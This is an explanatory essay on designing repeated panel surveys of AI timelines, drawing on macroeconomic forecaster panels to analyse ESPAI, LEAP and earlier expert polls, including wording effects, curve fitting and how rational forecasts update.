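# Designing repeated panel surveys of AI timelines: lessons from macroeconomic forecaster panels

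## What a forecaster panel measures, and how AI timelines have been surveyed

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. For example, someone might think there is a 10% chance that machines will outdo human workers at every task by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Researchers have collected such estimates from AI specialists since the early 1970s, and policy analysts now cite them as evidence about how much time remains to prepare. Most of these surveys questioned a group of people once. Economists, by contrast, have asked the same groups of people at regular intervals since the 1940s to forecast prices, output and unemployment. A survey that questions the same people at several dates is a panel, and each round of a repeated survey is a wave.

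The difference matters for the best-known series of AI forecasts, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts runs the survey, which asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites the last change as a 13-year shift within one year and counts it among several signs that expert forecasts have moved from mid-century toward the near term.

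They may well be right about the direction, but different people produced the three dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports responses to the 2016 wave from 352 researchers, 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted from two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 respondents from the same two conferences in 2022 and 2,778 from six publication venues in 2023. A gap of thirteen years between two groups could mean that most researchers moved their dates a little, that a minority moved them a great deal, or that nobody moved and the second group held earlier dates all along.

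The team's method for computing the headline date further obscures individual answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages the curves of all respondents, and takes the year at which the average reaches 50%. So "the median" in press accounts of ESPAI is the median of an averaged distribution, which may differ from the median respondent's answer.

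Answers to a question similar to the HLMI one give another reason for care. In each survey, a separate random subset of respondents estimates the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date for FAOL of 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between the first two surveys, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. A general change in views about the pace of AI would have moved both dates in the same direction.

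### Panels, targets and revisions

AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each wave and asks them almost the same questions, which makes ESPAI a repeated cross-section. In a rotating panel, each member is replaced after a set time, so consecutive waves share most of their members. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations is a rotating panel in which each household stays for up to twelve months. Matched respondents are people whose answers a researcher can link across two or more waves, whatever the survey's design.

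Forecasts also differ in whether the target stays fixed or moves as time passes. A fixed-event forecast keeps the same target. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability in 2026, and again in 2027, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will exist by the end of 2040. Both answers are about the same event, so a change from 30% to 40% is a revision of ten percentage points. A rolling-horizon forecast looks a set distance ahead, such as ten years. The target is then 2036 in the first wave and 2037 in the second, so a forecaster who moves from 30% to 32% may just be accounting for the extra year.

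A survey that collects a probability distribution from each forecaster can measure two kinds of spread. Disagreement is the spread of central forecasts across people, while individual uncertainty is the spread within one person's distribution. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both when they asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. For disagreement, the middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%. For individual uncertainty, the median expert saw a one-in-four chance of a share of 9% or less and a one-in-four chance of more than 28%. The two ranges are about equally wide here, but they can differ, since forecasters who all name the same year may each be very unsure of it.

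### The economic panels

The Livingston survey is the oldest of the main economic panels. Joseph Livingston, a Philadelphia newspaper columnist, started it in 1946, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. A few dozen economists from banks, industry, universities and government answer it every June and December. The same bank runs the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly panel that the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began in 1968. A few dozen professional forecasters typically reply. The European Central Bank has run a quarterly SPF since 1999, with banks, research institutes and other organisations across the European Union as members. Both central banks release the individual forecasts under identification numbers, so outsiders can follow a forecaster for years without learning who it is.

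Two commercial panels, by contrast, print each forecaster's name beside the forecast. Blue Chip Economic Indicators has polled around fifty US business economists every month since 1976, and Consensus Economics, a London firm, has collected monthly forecasts from banks and institutes in many countries since 1989. Their core questions cover growth and inflation in the current and next calendar years. A member who responds every month therefore forecasts the same year's growth 24 times, producing a long series of fixed-event forecasts.

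Most of these questions call for a single number. In the two SPFs, members also divide 100 points among intervals to show how likely they think each one is, for example 40 on inflation between 1.5% and 1.9% and 25 on the interval above it. Their answers show how uncertain each member is, as well as how much members disagree. Statistical offices publish actual growth and inflation within months, so every member also builds up a record of errors, which people who forecast HLMI for 2047 will not have soon.

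### The surveys of AI timelines

In the earliest poll on record, the British AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field in 1972. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with small polls at conferences in 2006, 2009 and 2011. In 2012 and 2013 they ran a larger poll of four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They had only a mailing list for the Greek group, but they sent everyone else a unique web link, so they knew who had replied in the other three groups. They thought it might be worthwhile to repeat the exercise later.

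ESPAI followed in 2016. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences and recontacted people who had answered in 2016. The 2022 ESPAI team also matched some of its respondents to their 2016 answers. Murphy and colleagues found no other repeated sample of AI experts before their own. AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2023 and 2024. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts reports a 2023 response rate of 15% of roughly 20,000 researchers and presumes that some respondents had taken an earlier wave.

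The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers kept each person's answers and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. All the forecasts date from the summer and autumn of 2022, so they don't show how the participants' views changed in later years.

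| Survey | Date | Population | Respondents | Links between one person's answers at different dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | None: one round |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two conference groups, Greek AI association, 100 top-cited authors | 170 of 549 | None: one round, though the team could identify respondents in three groups |
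| ESPAI | 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 of 1,634 | Starting point for later matching |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, plus 2016 respondents | Several hundred | Partial, to 2016 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | Partial, to 2016 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters and domain experts | 169 | Within the tournament |
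| ESPAI | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | Fresh sample |
| LEAP | Since June 2025 | Experts, superforecasters, US public | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | Every wave |

The last row, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is the first continuing panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and recruits experts of the kind policymakers tend to consult. Murphy and colleagues listed candidates in four groups: computer scientists, chosen mainly by citations and highly rated conference papers; economists, including those who study AI; staff of leading AI companies; and researchers at policy institutes. Invitees could recommend others. The first three waves drew 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The superforecasters were recruited through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list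 of them, and members of the public came mostly from the institute's earlier studies.

People who accept an invitation differ from those who do not. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the target list but 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but 8% of respondents. The team reweights the expert answers to correct for this and reports that its main findings hardly change.

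The plan is to survey members every month for at least three years, with five or six questions each time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. There are also prizes for well-argued written rationales and for accuracy. The accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, which are formulas under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting true beliefs. The surveys have been slightly less frequent than monthly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, which closed on July 7, 2026, about thirteen months after the launch.

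### Four reasons a headline date moves

When the date forecast by a survey of AI timelines shifts, most readers assume that researchers changed their beliefs because they learned something, such as that a new system can do what they had thought was decades away.

A change in who responds can have the same effect even if no one learns anything. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among attendees of the two conferences on artificial general intelligence and between 2048 and 2050 in each of the other three groups. The conference attendees supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and the overall median was 2040. Without them, it would have been between 2048 and 2050. The gap was wider in the 2016 wave of ESPAI. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a combined 50% date 30 years ahead, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in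 North America, so a shift in the geography of AI research could move the headline date substantially.

A change in a survey question is easy to miss when the label stays the same. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". ESPAI's definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the easier definition should yield earlier dates, other things being equal, so the difference between 2040 in the older survey and 2061 in theirs does not show growing pessimism about progress. Smaller differences in wording also affect answers, including whether respondents give a year or a probability.

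A person's forecast date can move later as time passes, even if they learn nothing new. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, as long as it has not yet arrived, will always put the 50% point about 34 years away. They would say 2050 in 2016 and 2056 in 2022 without having changed their mind. Between ESPAI's first two waves, the forecast date barely moved, from 2061 to 2060, while the distance to it shrank from 45 years to about 37. If the 2016 respondents had reasoned like the person in this example, a nearly unchanged date six years later would mean that opinion had moved toward faster progress.

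Several of these causes look like weak explanations for the fall from 2060 to 2047. The HLMI question was the same in both waves, and a year without HLMI would, if anything, have pushed the date later. Grace and colleagues added four venues in 2023, but found that respondents from the new and original venues held similar opinions. Their significance test, which used the respondents who gave years for set probabilities, makes it very unlikely that the gap came from sampling chance (p = .0001). ChatGPT was also released between the waves. Changed beliefs are therefore the most likely main cause, though the mix of people who published at these venues and chose to reply may have shifted as well. Because the two waves used separate samples, nobody can work out how many researchers changed their minds or by how much.

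LEAP has begun to provide that kind of evidence, though so far about AI's impact rather than about a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first question that the panel answered twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Members forecast how important AI will have become by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. In all, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These average changes were modest, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

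## Asking about a date: fixed events, rolling horizons and wording

Only forecasts of a fixed event yield revisions. As Yetman (2018) explains in *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, when the outcome is the same from one round to the next, a change in the forecast must come from changed expectations.

Half of ESPAI fails this condition, because a random half of respondents get the "fixed-years" version, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years of the survey. The target years were therefore 2026, 2036 and 2056 in the 2016 survey; 2032, 2042 and 2062 in 2022; and 2033, 2043 and 2063 in 2023, with no year repeated. The wording never changed. To keep the waves consistent, Grace and colleagues even kept a slip from 2016, when the HLMI question said 40 years where most of the others said 50.

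Some notation shows what goes wrong. Write F₂₀₂₂(2032) for the probability that a person gave in 2022 to HLMI by 2032. The change in that person's ten-year forecast between the two waves is

F₂₀₂₃(2033) − F₂₀₂₂(2032) = [F₂₀₂₃(2033) − F₂₀₂₂(2033)] + [F₂₀₂₂(2033) − F₂₀₂₂(2032)].

The first bracket is the revision. The second is the probability that the person had already placed on the year 2033 in 2022, so it doesn't reflect a change of mind. In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-years question were 10% within ten years, 30% within twenty and 50% within forty. Between the ten-year and twenty-year marks, the probability rises by about two percentage points a year, so the second bracket would be about two points for waves a year apart and about twelve for waves six years apart.

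The other half of ESPAI's respondents get the "fixed-probabilities" version, which asks how many years it will take for the chance that HLMI exists to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Researchers can add the survey year to each answer to get a calendar date and compare the dates across waves, although these dates also drift as time passes without HLMI.

### Converting one kind of forecast into the other

Economists usually have the opposite problem. Panels such as Consensus Economics collect fixed-event forecasts of inflation in the current and next calendar years, but many of their users want to know what forecasters expect over the next twelve months. Fixed-event forecasts also make it hard to compare disagreement over time. By December most of the year's data are in, so forecasts for the current year will be closer together than they were in January, even if the economy has become no easier to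 predict.

The usual remedy is to average the two forecasts, weighting each by its year's share of the next twelve months. Yetman explains that in October, this year's forecast gets a weight of 3/12 and next year's gets 9/12. If a forecaster expects 2% inflation this year and 3% next year, the twelve-month forecast would be 2.75%.

The US SPF allows a test of this rule, because its members forecast inflation by quarter as well as by year. Yetman built each member's true twelve-month forecast from the quarterly figures and compared it with the weighted average. The two typically differed by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the inflation rate.

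Better weights help a great deal. *Approximating Fixed-Horizon Forecasts Using Fixed-Event Forecasts* (Knüppel and Vladu, 2016) derives the weights that minimise the expected squared error. It starts from the fact that annual inflation in the Consensus survey compares this year's average price level with last year's, so price rises late last year push up this year's figure. Suppose prices rose at a 6% annual rate throughout last year and a forecaster now expects 2% from January on. The current-year forecast will be close to 4%, because almost half of it reflects last year's increases, while the next-year forecast will be 2%. In January, the usual rule puts all the weight on the current-year forecast, so it gives nearly 4% for the next twelve months although the forecaster expects 2%. In this simple case, the best weight on the current-year forecast is zero.

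Knüppel and Vladu tested their weights on 13 economies for which Consensus Economics also publishes true one-year-ahead forecasts. For forecasts made in March, the usual rule gives the current year a weight of 0.75, while the best weight is 0.04 for inflation and zero for growth. Across all rounds, their weights cut the average squared error by more than half. Both methods understated disagreement among forecasters, but the usual rule understated it more because it relies more on past data that every forecaster already knows.

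Converting fixed-event forecasts to fixed-horizon ones is harder for whole probability distributions than for single numbers. *From fixed-event to fixed-horizon density forecasts* proposes weighting the fixed-event forecasts so that actual outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the combined forecast. Choosing those weights requires a long record of outcomes, which exists for inflation but not for HLMI.

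For AI timelines, a curve fitted to each person's three answers serves a similar purpose. Suppose a respondent in 2022 gave HLMI a 30% chance by 2042 and a 50% chance by 2062. A straight line between those points gives 31% by 2043. If the same person answers 31% for 2043 in the 2023 survey, the revision is zero, even though their answer to the twenty-year question rose from 30% to 31%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives this as one reason to fit curves. Another is that curves put both halves of ESPAI, the answers given as years and those given as probabilities, on one scale.

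The result becomes less reliable the further it is from the nearest real answer. Moving from 2042 to 2043 is safe under almost any curve. The shape of the curve matters more when comparing the 2016 and 2023 waves at 2063, because the 2016 curves must be extended seven years past their last point. ESPAI respondents never see the curves, so they cannot object to them.

### How much the wording matters

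ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to give either years for set probabilities or probabilities for set years, so any systematic difference between the two groups' forecasts comes from the wording. In 2023, the combined forecast of the group that gave years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, or about 2040. The combined forecast of the group that gave probabilities reached it in 34 years, or about 2057. Grace and colleagues found that asking for probabilities in set years produced later forecasts in all three waves.

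The gap also appears in the raw answers, before curve fitting. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the median respondent asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% said in 20 years. The other half of the sample, asked for probabilities at fixed horizons, gave a median of 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. A question about retail salespeople shows the same pattern. The median respondent to the fixed-years version gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043, while about 85% of respondents to the fixed-probabilities version put the 50% point at or before that year.

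So a seemingly trivial change in wording moves the date by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This doesn't mean the shift was an artefact of wording, because both surveys split respondents evenly between the two versions, so the effect was present in both headline dates. Grace and colleagues point out that even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Still, the size of the effect is a reason to doubt the level of any single date, and changing the mix of versions between surveys could distort the trend. Had AI Impacts dropped the fixed-years version in 2023, the headline date would have been around 2040 instead of 2047, and the apparent shift since 2022 would have been about 20 years.

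The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, with FAOL 69 years later in the 2023 survey. Respondents evidently did not read the questions literally. An occupation is either a set of tasks or one complex task, so on a literal reading FAOL should come first or at about the same time.

The two questions differ in more than their definitions. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents to the FAOL question estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these differences matters, and they can't find out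 from this survey because the questions differed in all these ways at once.

| Comparison of 50% dates | Earlier date | Later date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 wave against 2022 wave | 2047 | 2060 | 13 |
| HLMI in 2023, fixed probabilities against fixed years | about 2040 | about 2057 | 17 |
| FAOL, 2023 wave against 2022 wave | 2116 | 2164 | 48 |
| 2023 wave, HLMI against FAOL | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

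Readers mostly see the earlier of the 2023 survey's two dates, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

### From three answers to a headline date

An analyst makes several decisions in turning the raw answers into a headline date such as 2047. Adamczewski went back to the 2023 data and changed these decisions one at a time.

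The gamma distribution that the ESPAI team fits to each person's three answers has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. The loss function, the formula that scores how badly a curve misses, determines where the fitted curve misses and by how much. The team used squared error, which is the sum of (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. It treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad in the middle of the scale and near certainty. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years out, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That is a modest miss in squared error, but it changes the odds from nine to one to several thousand to one.

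Adamczewski prefers log loss, which adds up −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] and penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more heavily than squared error does. By his informal count, squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The objections to the gamma curves are sound, but they don't explain the headline result. They would matter more in a panel, which studies individual curves, because a bad fit in one wave could look like a revision.

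To combine the curves, the ESPAI team averages them, while Adamczewski takes the median, which he finds gives the same answer whether one works with probabilities or with years. Averaging the years doesn't give a useful figure, because a few people answer "never". The ESPAI team coded that answer as 100 million years in 2023, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70.

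The mean and median probabilities differ when responses are skewed. For FAOL by 2040, most respondents gave a probability close to zero and a few gave a high one, so the mean is well above the median. For 2100, responses cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of 50% would describe few respondents. For 2500, most respondents think FAOL is nearly certain, but a minority gave much lower probabilities, which pull the mean below the median. The median therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean, and produces a narrower distribution.

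| Question and method (2023 data) | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These are Adamczewski's figures, and his 2110 for FAOL is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The median's effect is clearest in the 80% column, where the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103. That is earlier than either question does under the mean, even though half the pooled forecast's weight comes from the FAOL answers. The separate 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL hardly depend on the method, so the headline date moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because the two questions are pooled with equal weight.

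Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL dates because readers will remember only one number even when given two, and they will choose the one that suits them. That is a fair argument about communication, but he has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is. Pooling also has a clear drawback for tracking change, because a pooled series would have hidden that the two dates moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022.

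Timelines can also appear to shorten or lengthen depending on which percentile is reported. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the date for a 10% chance moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. Some of the delay in the 10% date is due to seven years having passed without HLMI.

### Forecasts of what the panel will say

LEAP avoids some of these problems because the same people answer in each wave. But several of its questions are complicated in another way, because members have to predict what the panel will say in future instead of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute did this so it could score the answers against a later vote of the panel.

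The first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. Forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning. Two people who expect 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would both answer 30%, even if one is barely confident in that figure and the other is almost certain.

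titotal, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under that name, worked through the consequences the following month. Take a forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster is 90% sure that the panel will recognise it. If it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will say it did. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%, well above the forecaster's own 23%.

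The best answer to a question about the share of votes also depends on how the institute scores forecasts. Suppose 90% of members would vote "rapid" in a world of rapid progress and 20% would do so otherwise. The expected share is again 36%, which is the best answer if the institute uses squared error, as it does for this question. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Few respondents will have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. The institute's staff had described it in two different ways in the same report, and neither description was quite right.

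By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The team defended the question by arguing that nobody could score a direct one about "rapid progress", because people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn member's own view from what that member expects others to conclude. titotal replied that one number cannot separate the two. A forecaster may answer 50% because they trust the panel and give rapid progress a 50% chance, or because they think the panel will vote at random.

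The correction fixed the description of the result but could not recover what respondents had meant. If the institute asks the panel the same question again and the 23% becomes 30%, members may have changed their views about AI or their expectations of how other members will answer, or some may have read the question correctly for the first time. titotal's suggestion of asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking separately what the panel will say, would deal with most of this. The institute could report the scenario probabilities and score the predictions of the panel's answers.

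Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even "slow progress" had AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. If the least ambitious option is already ambitious, it may raise respondents' expectations. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some people had argued the slow scenario was already here. They could both be right. Measuring the effect would require giving a random part of the panel a second version with a less ambitious slow scenario.

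### The AGI question in LEAP's eighth wave

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI directly. Members first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

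The wording is better than that of the 2030 scenarios because members estimate the probability of a majority rather than a share of votes. Their answers still depend on how they expect the panel to judge, so a member who expects colleagues to be slow to concede that AGI has arrived should give a later date than they would for AGI itself.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does happen, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute's summary says most experts expect AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur ...". A hurried reader will take this to mean that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050, when that figure assumes AGI happens.

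They don't, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. To put that chance back, multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The same step gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, halfway between the 50% and 75% points. A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%.

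This calculation is only approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two separate sets of answers. Suppose a panel has three members. The first is certain that AGI will come before 2100, but gives only a 20% chance that, if it does, it will come by 2050. The second answers the same two questions with 80% and 50%. The third, who thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, answers 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The institute has the individual answers, so it can multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

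LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are close, but this is weak evidence that the two groups of experts agree, because the surveys asked different questions. Unlike LEAP's date, ESPAI's is unconditional, covers physical as well as mental work, and depends on feasibility instead of on a vote.

### Questions that can last for several waves

The easiest protection is to keep the wording fixed, both in the question and in everything around it. The instruction about scientific activity and the run of questions about truck drivers and surgeons may have contributed to the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL results, so a team that preserved the definition but moved the question to another part of the survey could shift the answers without noticing. The team should also keep the analysis fixed or, if it adopts a better curve or average, apply the new method to every earlier wave. In 2022 the ESPAI team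 replaced "never" with the latest year that anyone else had given, and in 2023 it used 100 million years, though the choice of upper bound made no difference to the results in this case.

Targets should be calendar dates. If every wave asks for the probability of HLMI by the end of 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2050, the organisers can calculate revisions by subtraction, without fitting a curve. As dates pass, they can add later ones. Calendar dates also prevent a common error. ESPAI asks for a number of years, but some respondents entered a date such as 2033, which the team then had to convert. An online form can easily catch other mistakes by asking respondents to check their answers before they submit them. In 2023 the team discarded answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, although an event that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year.

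Each member should answer both versions, giving probabilities for set years and years for set probabilities. AI Impacts keeps every ESPAI respondent on one version throughout to avoid confusion, which is reasonable in a survey that takes most people about a quarter of an hour and that many will take only once. But as a result, nobody knows whether the 17-year gap reflects a modest inconsistency in nearly everyone or a huge one in a few people. Asking each panel member both versions would show which. If a member's two answers conflict, the survey can show them side by side and ask which is closer to the member's view, while keeping the original answers. Because the first answer will influence the second, the organisers should randomise which version comes first and keep that order fixed for each member in later waves. Most of any bias from the order will then cancel out when they measure how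 a member's answers change between waves.

Sometimes a definition has to change, perhaps because technology has overtaken it or because respondents clearly misread it. The survey should then ask the old and new questions together for a while, with random halves of the panel seeing them in opposite orders. If the old wording gives a median of 2045 and the new one 2050 in the same wave, the difference in wording explains the five-year gap, and an analyst can adjust for it to link the two series. One shared wave may not be enough, however, because the gap can change. The gap between the answers on HLMI and FAOL, two questions that look nearly equivalent, was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. An analyst who linked the series using only the 2022 gap would have been off by 35 years in 2023.

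## How a timeline should move when nothing surprising happens

Before the organisers of a panel can call a revision too small, too large or too late, they need to know how a sensible forecaster would have revised. Probability theory supplies one firm requirement. A person's probability for an event today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If pₜ is the probability at time t, and E is the expected value given what the person knows at that time, then

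pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁].

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value always equals its current value. Suppose someone gives AGI by the end of 2040 a 30% chance and expects next month's model release to move that figure to either 20% or 50%. They must think 20% is twice as likely as 50%, because ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 50 = 30. If they thought the two equally likely, the average would be 35%, and they should say 35% now.

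Nobody who obeys the rule can therefore be certain that their probability will rise, as Pruss (2023) proves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more practical version, that a probability has at most a 1/x chance of growing x-fold. For example, someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance should be at least 90% sure that they will never get to 20%.

### Updates with a predictable direction

A rational forecaster's next revision need not be as likely to go up as down, but predictable revisions have drawn criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, once complained of "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better reasoner would have jumped to years earlier. He thought a sane person's beliefs should follow a random walk, and he wondered whether Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, would do better if they predicted what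 its forecast would be three years later. The blogger Scott Alexander worried similarly about a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* (2022) reproduces a passage in which he says that in a stock market, someone would have noticed the pattern and bet against it.

A reader of that post replied with the example of a ten-sided die rolled once a day for ten days. The chance of at least one zero starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after the first roll, 57% after the second, and eventually 10% before the last. Each forecast is correct. On the first day there is a 90% chance of a small fall and a 10% chance of a jump to 100%, so the expected change is zero.

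*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) makes the general argument that today's probability has to be the mean of tomorrow's possible probabilities, but that these need not be spread symmetrically around it. If they are skewed, with many small moves one way and a few large ones the other, the direction of the next revision is predictable most of the time. Questions about whether something will happen by a given date usually have this skew.

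Skew also arises without a deadline. Lewis imagines giving Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election a few months before the vote. Since Macron is the favourite, the next piece of evidence will probably favour him. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. A forecaster could then revise upward several times in a row without having been slow to respond to evidence.

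Even when nothing surprising happens, an AI timeline can drift in either direction, depending on how much warning the forecaster expects. Suppose two people both give AGI by 2040 a 70% chance. The one who thinks it would arrive with little warning should expect to lower that figure a little in most years, while the one who expects years of visible progress first should expect to raise it in most years. So a panel that drifts one way for several waves is not necessarily irrational, and the organisers need to know what signs the members are looking for before they can say which drift to expect.

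Forecasters can also expect their forecasts to move away from the outcome they think most likely. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a boat is going down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passengers therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate of the risk to 10%, though they still think they will probably survive. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it only slightly dangerous may likewise expect to become more worried before becoming less worried.

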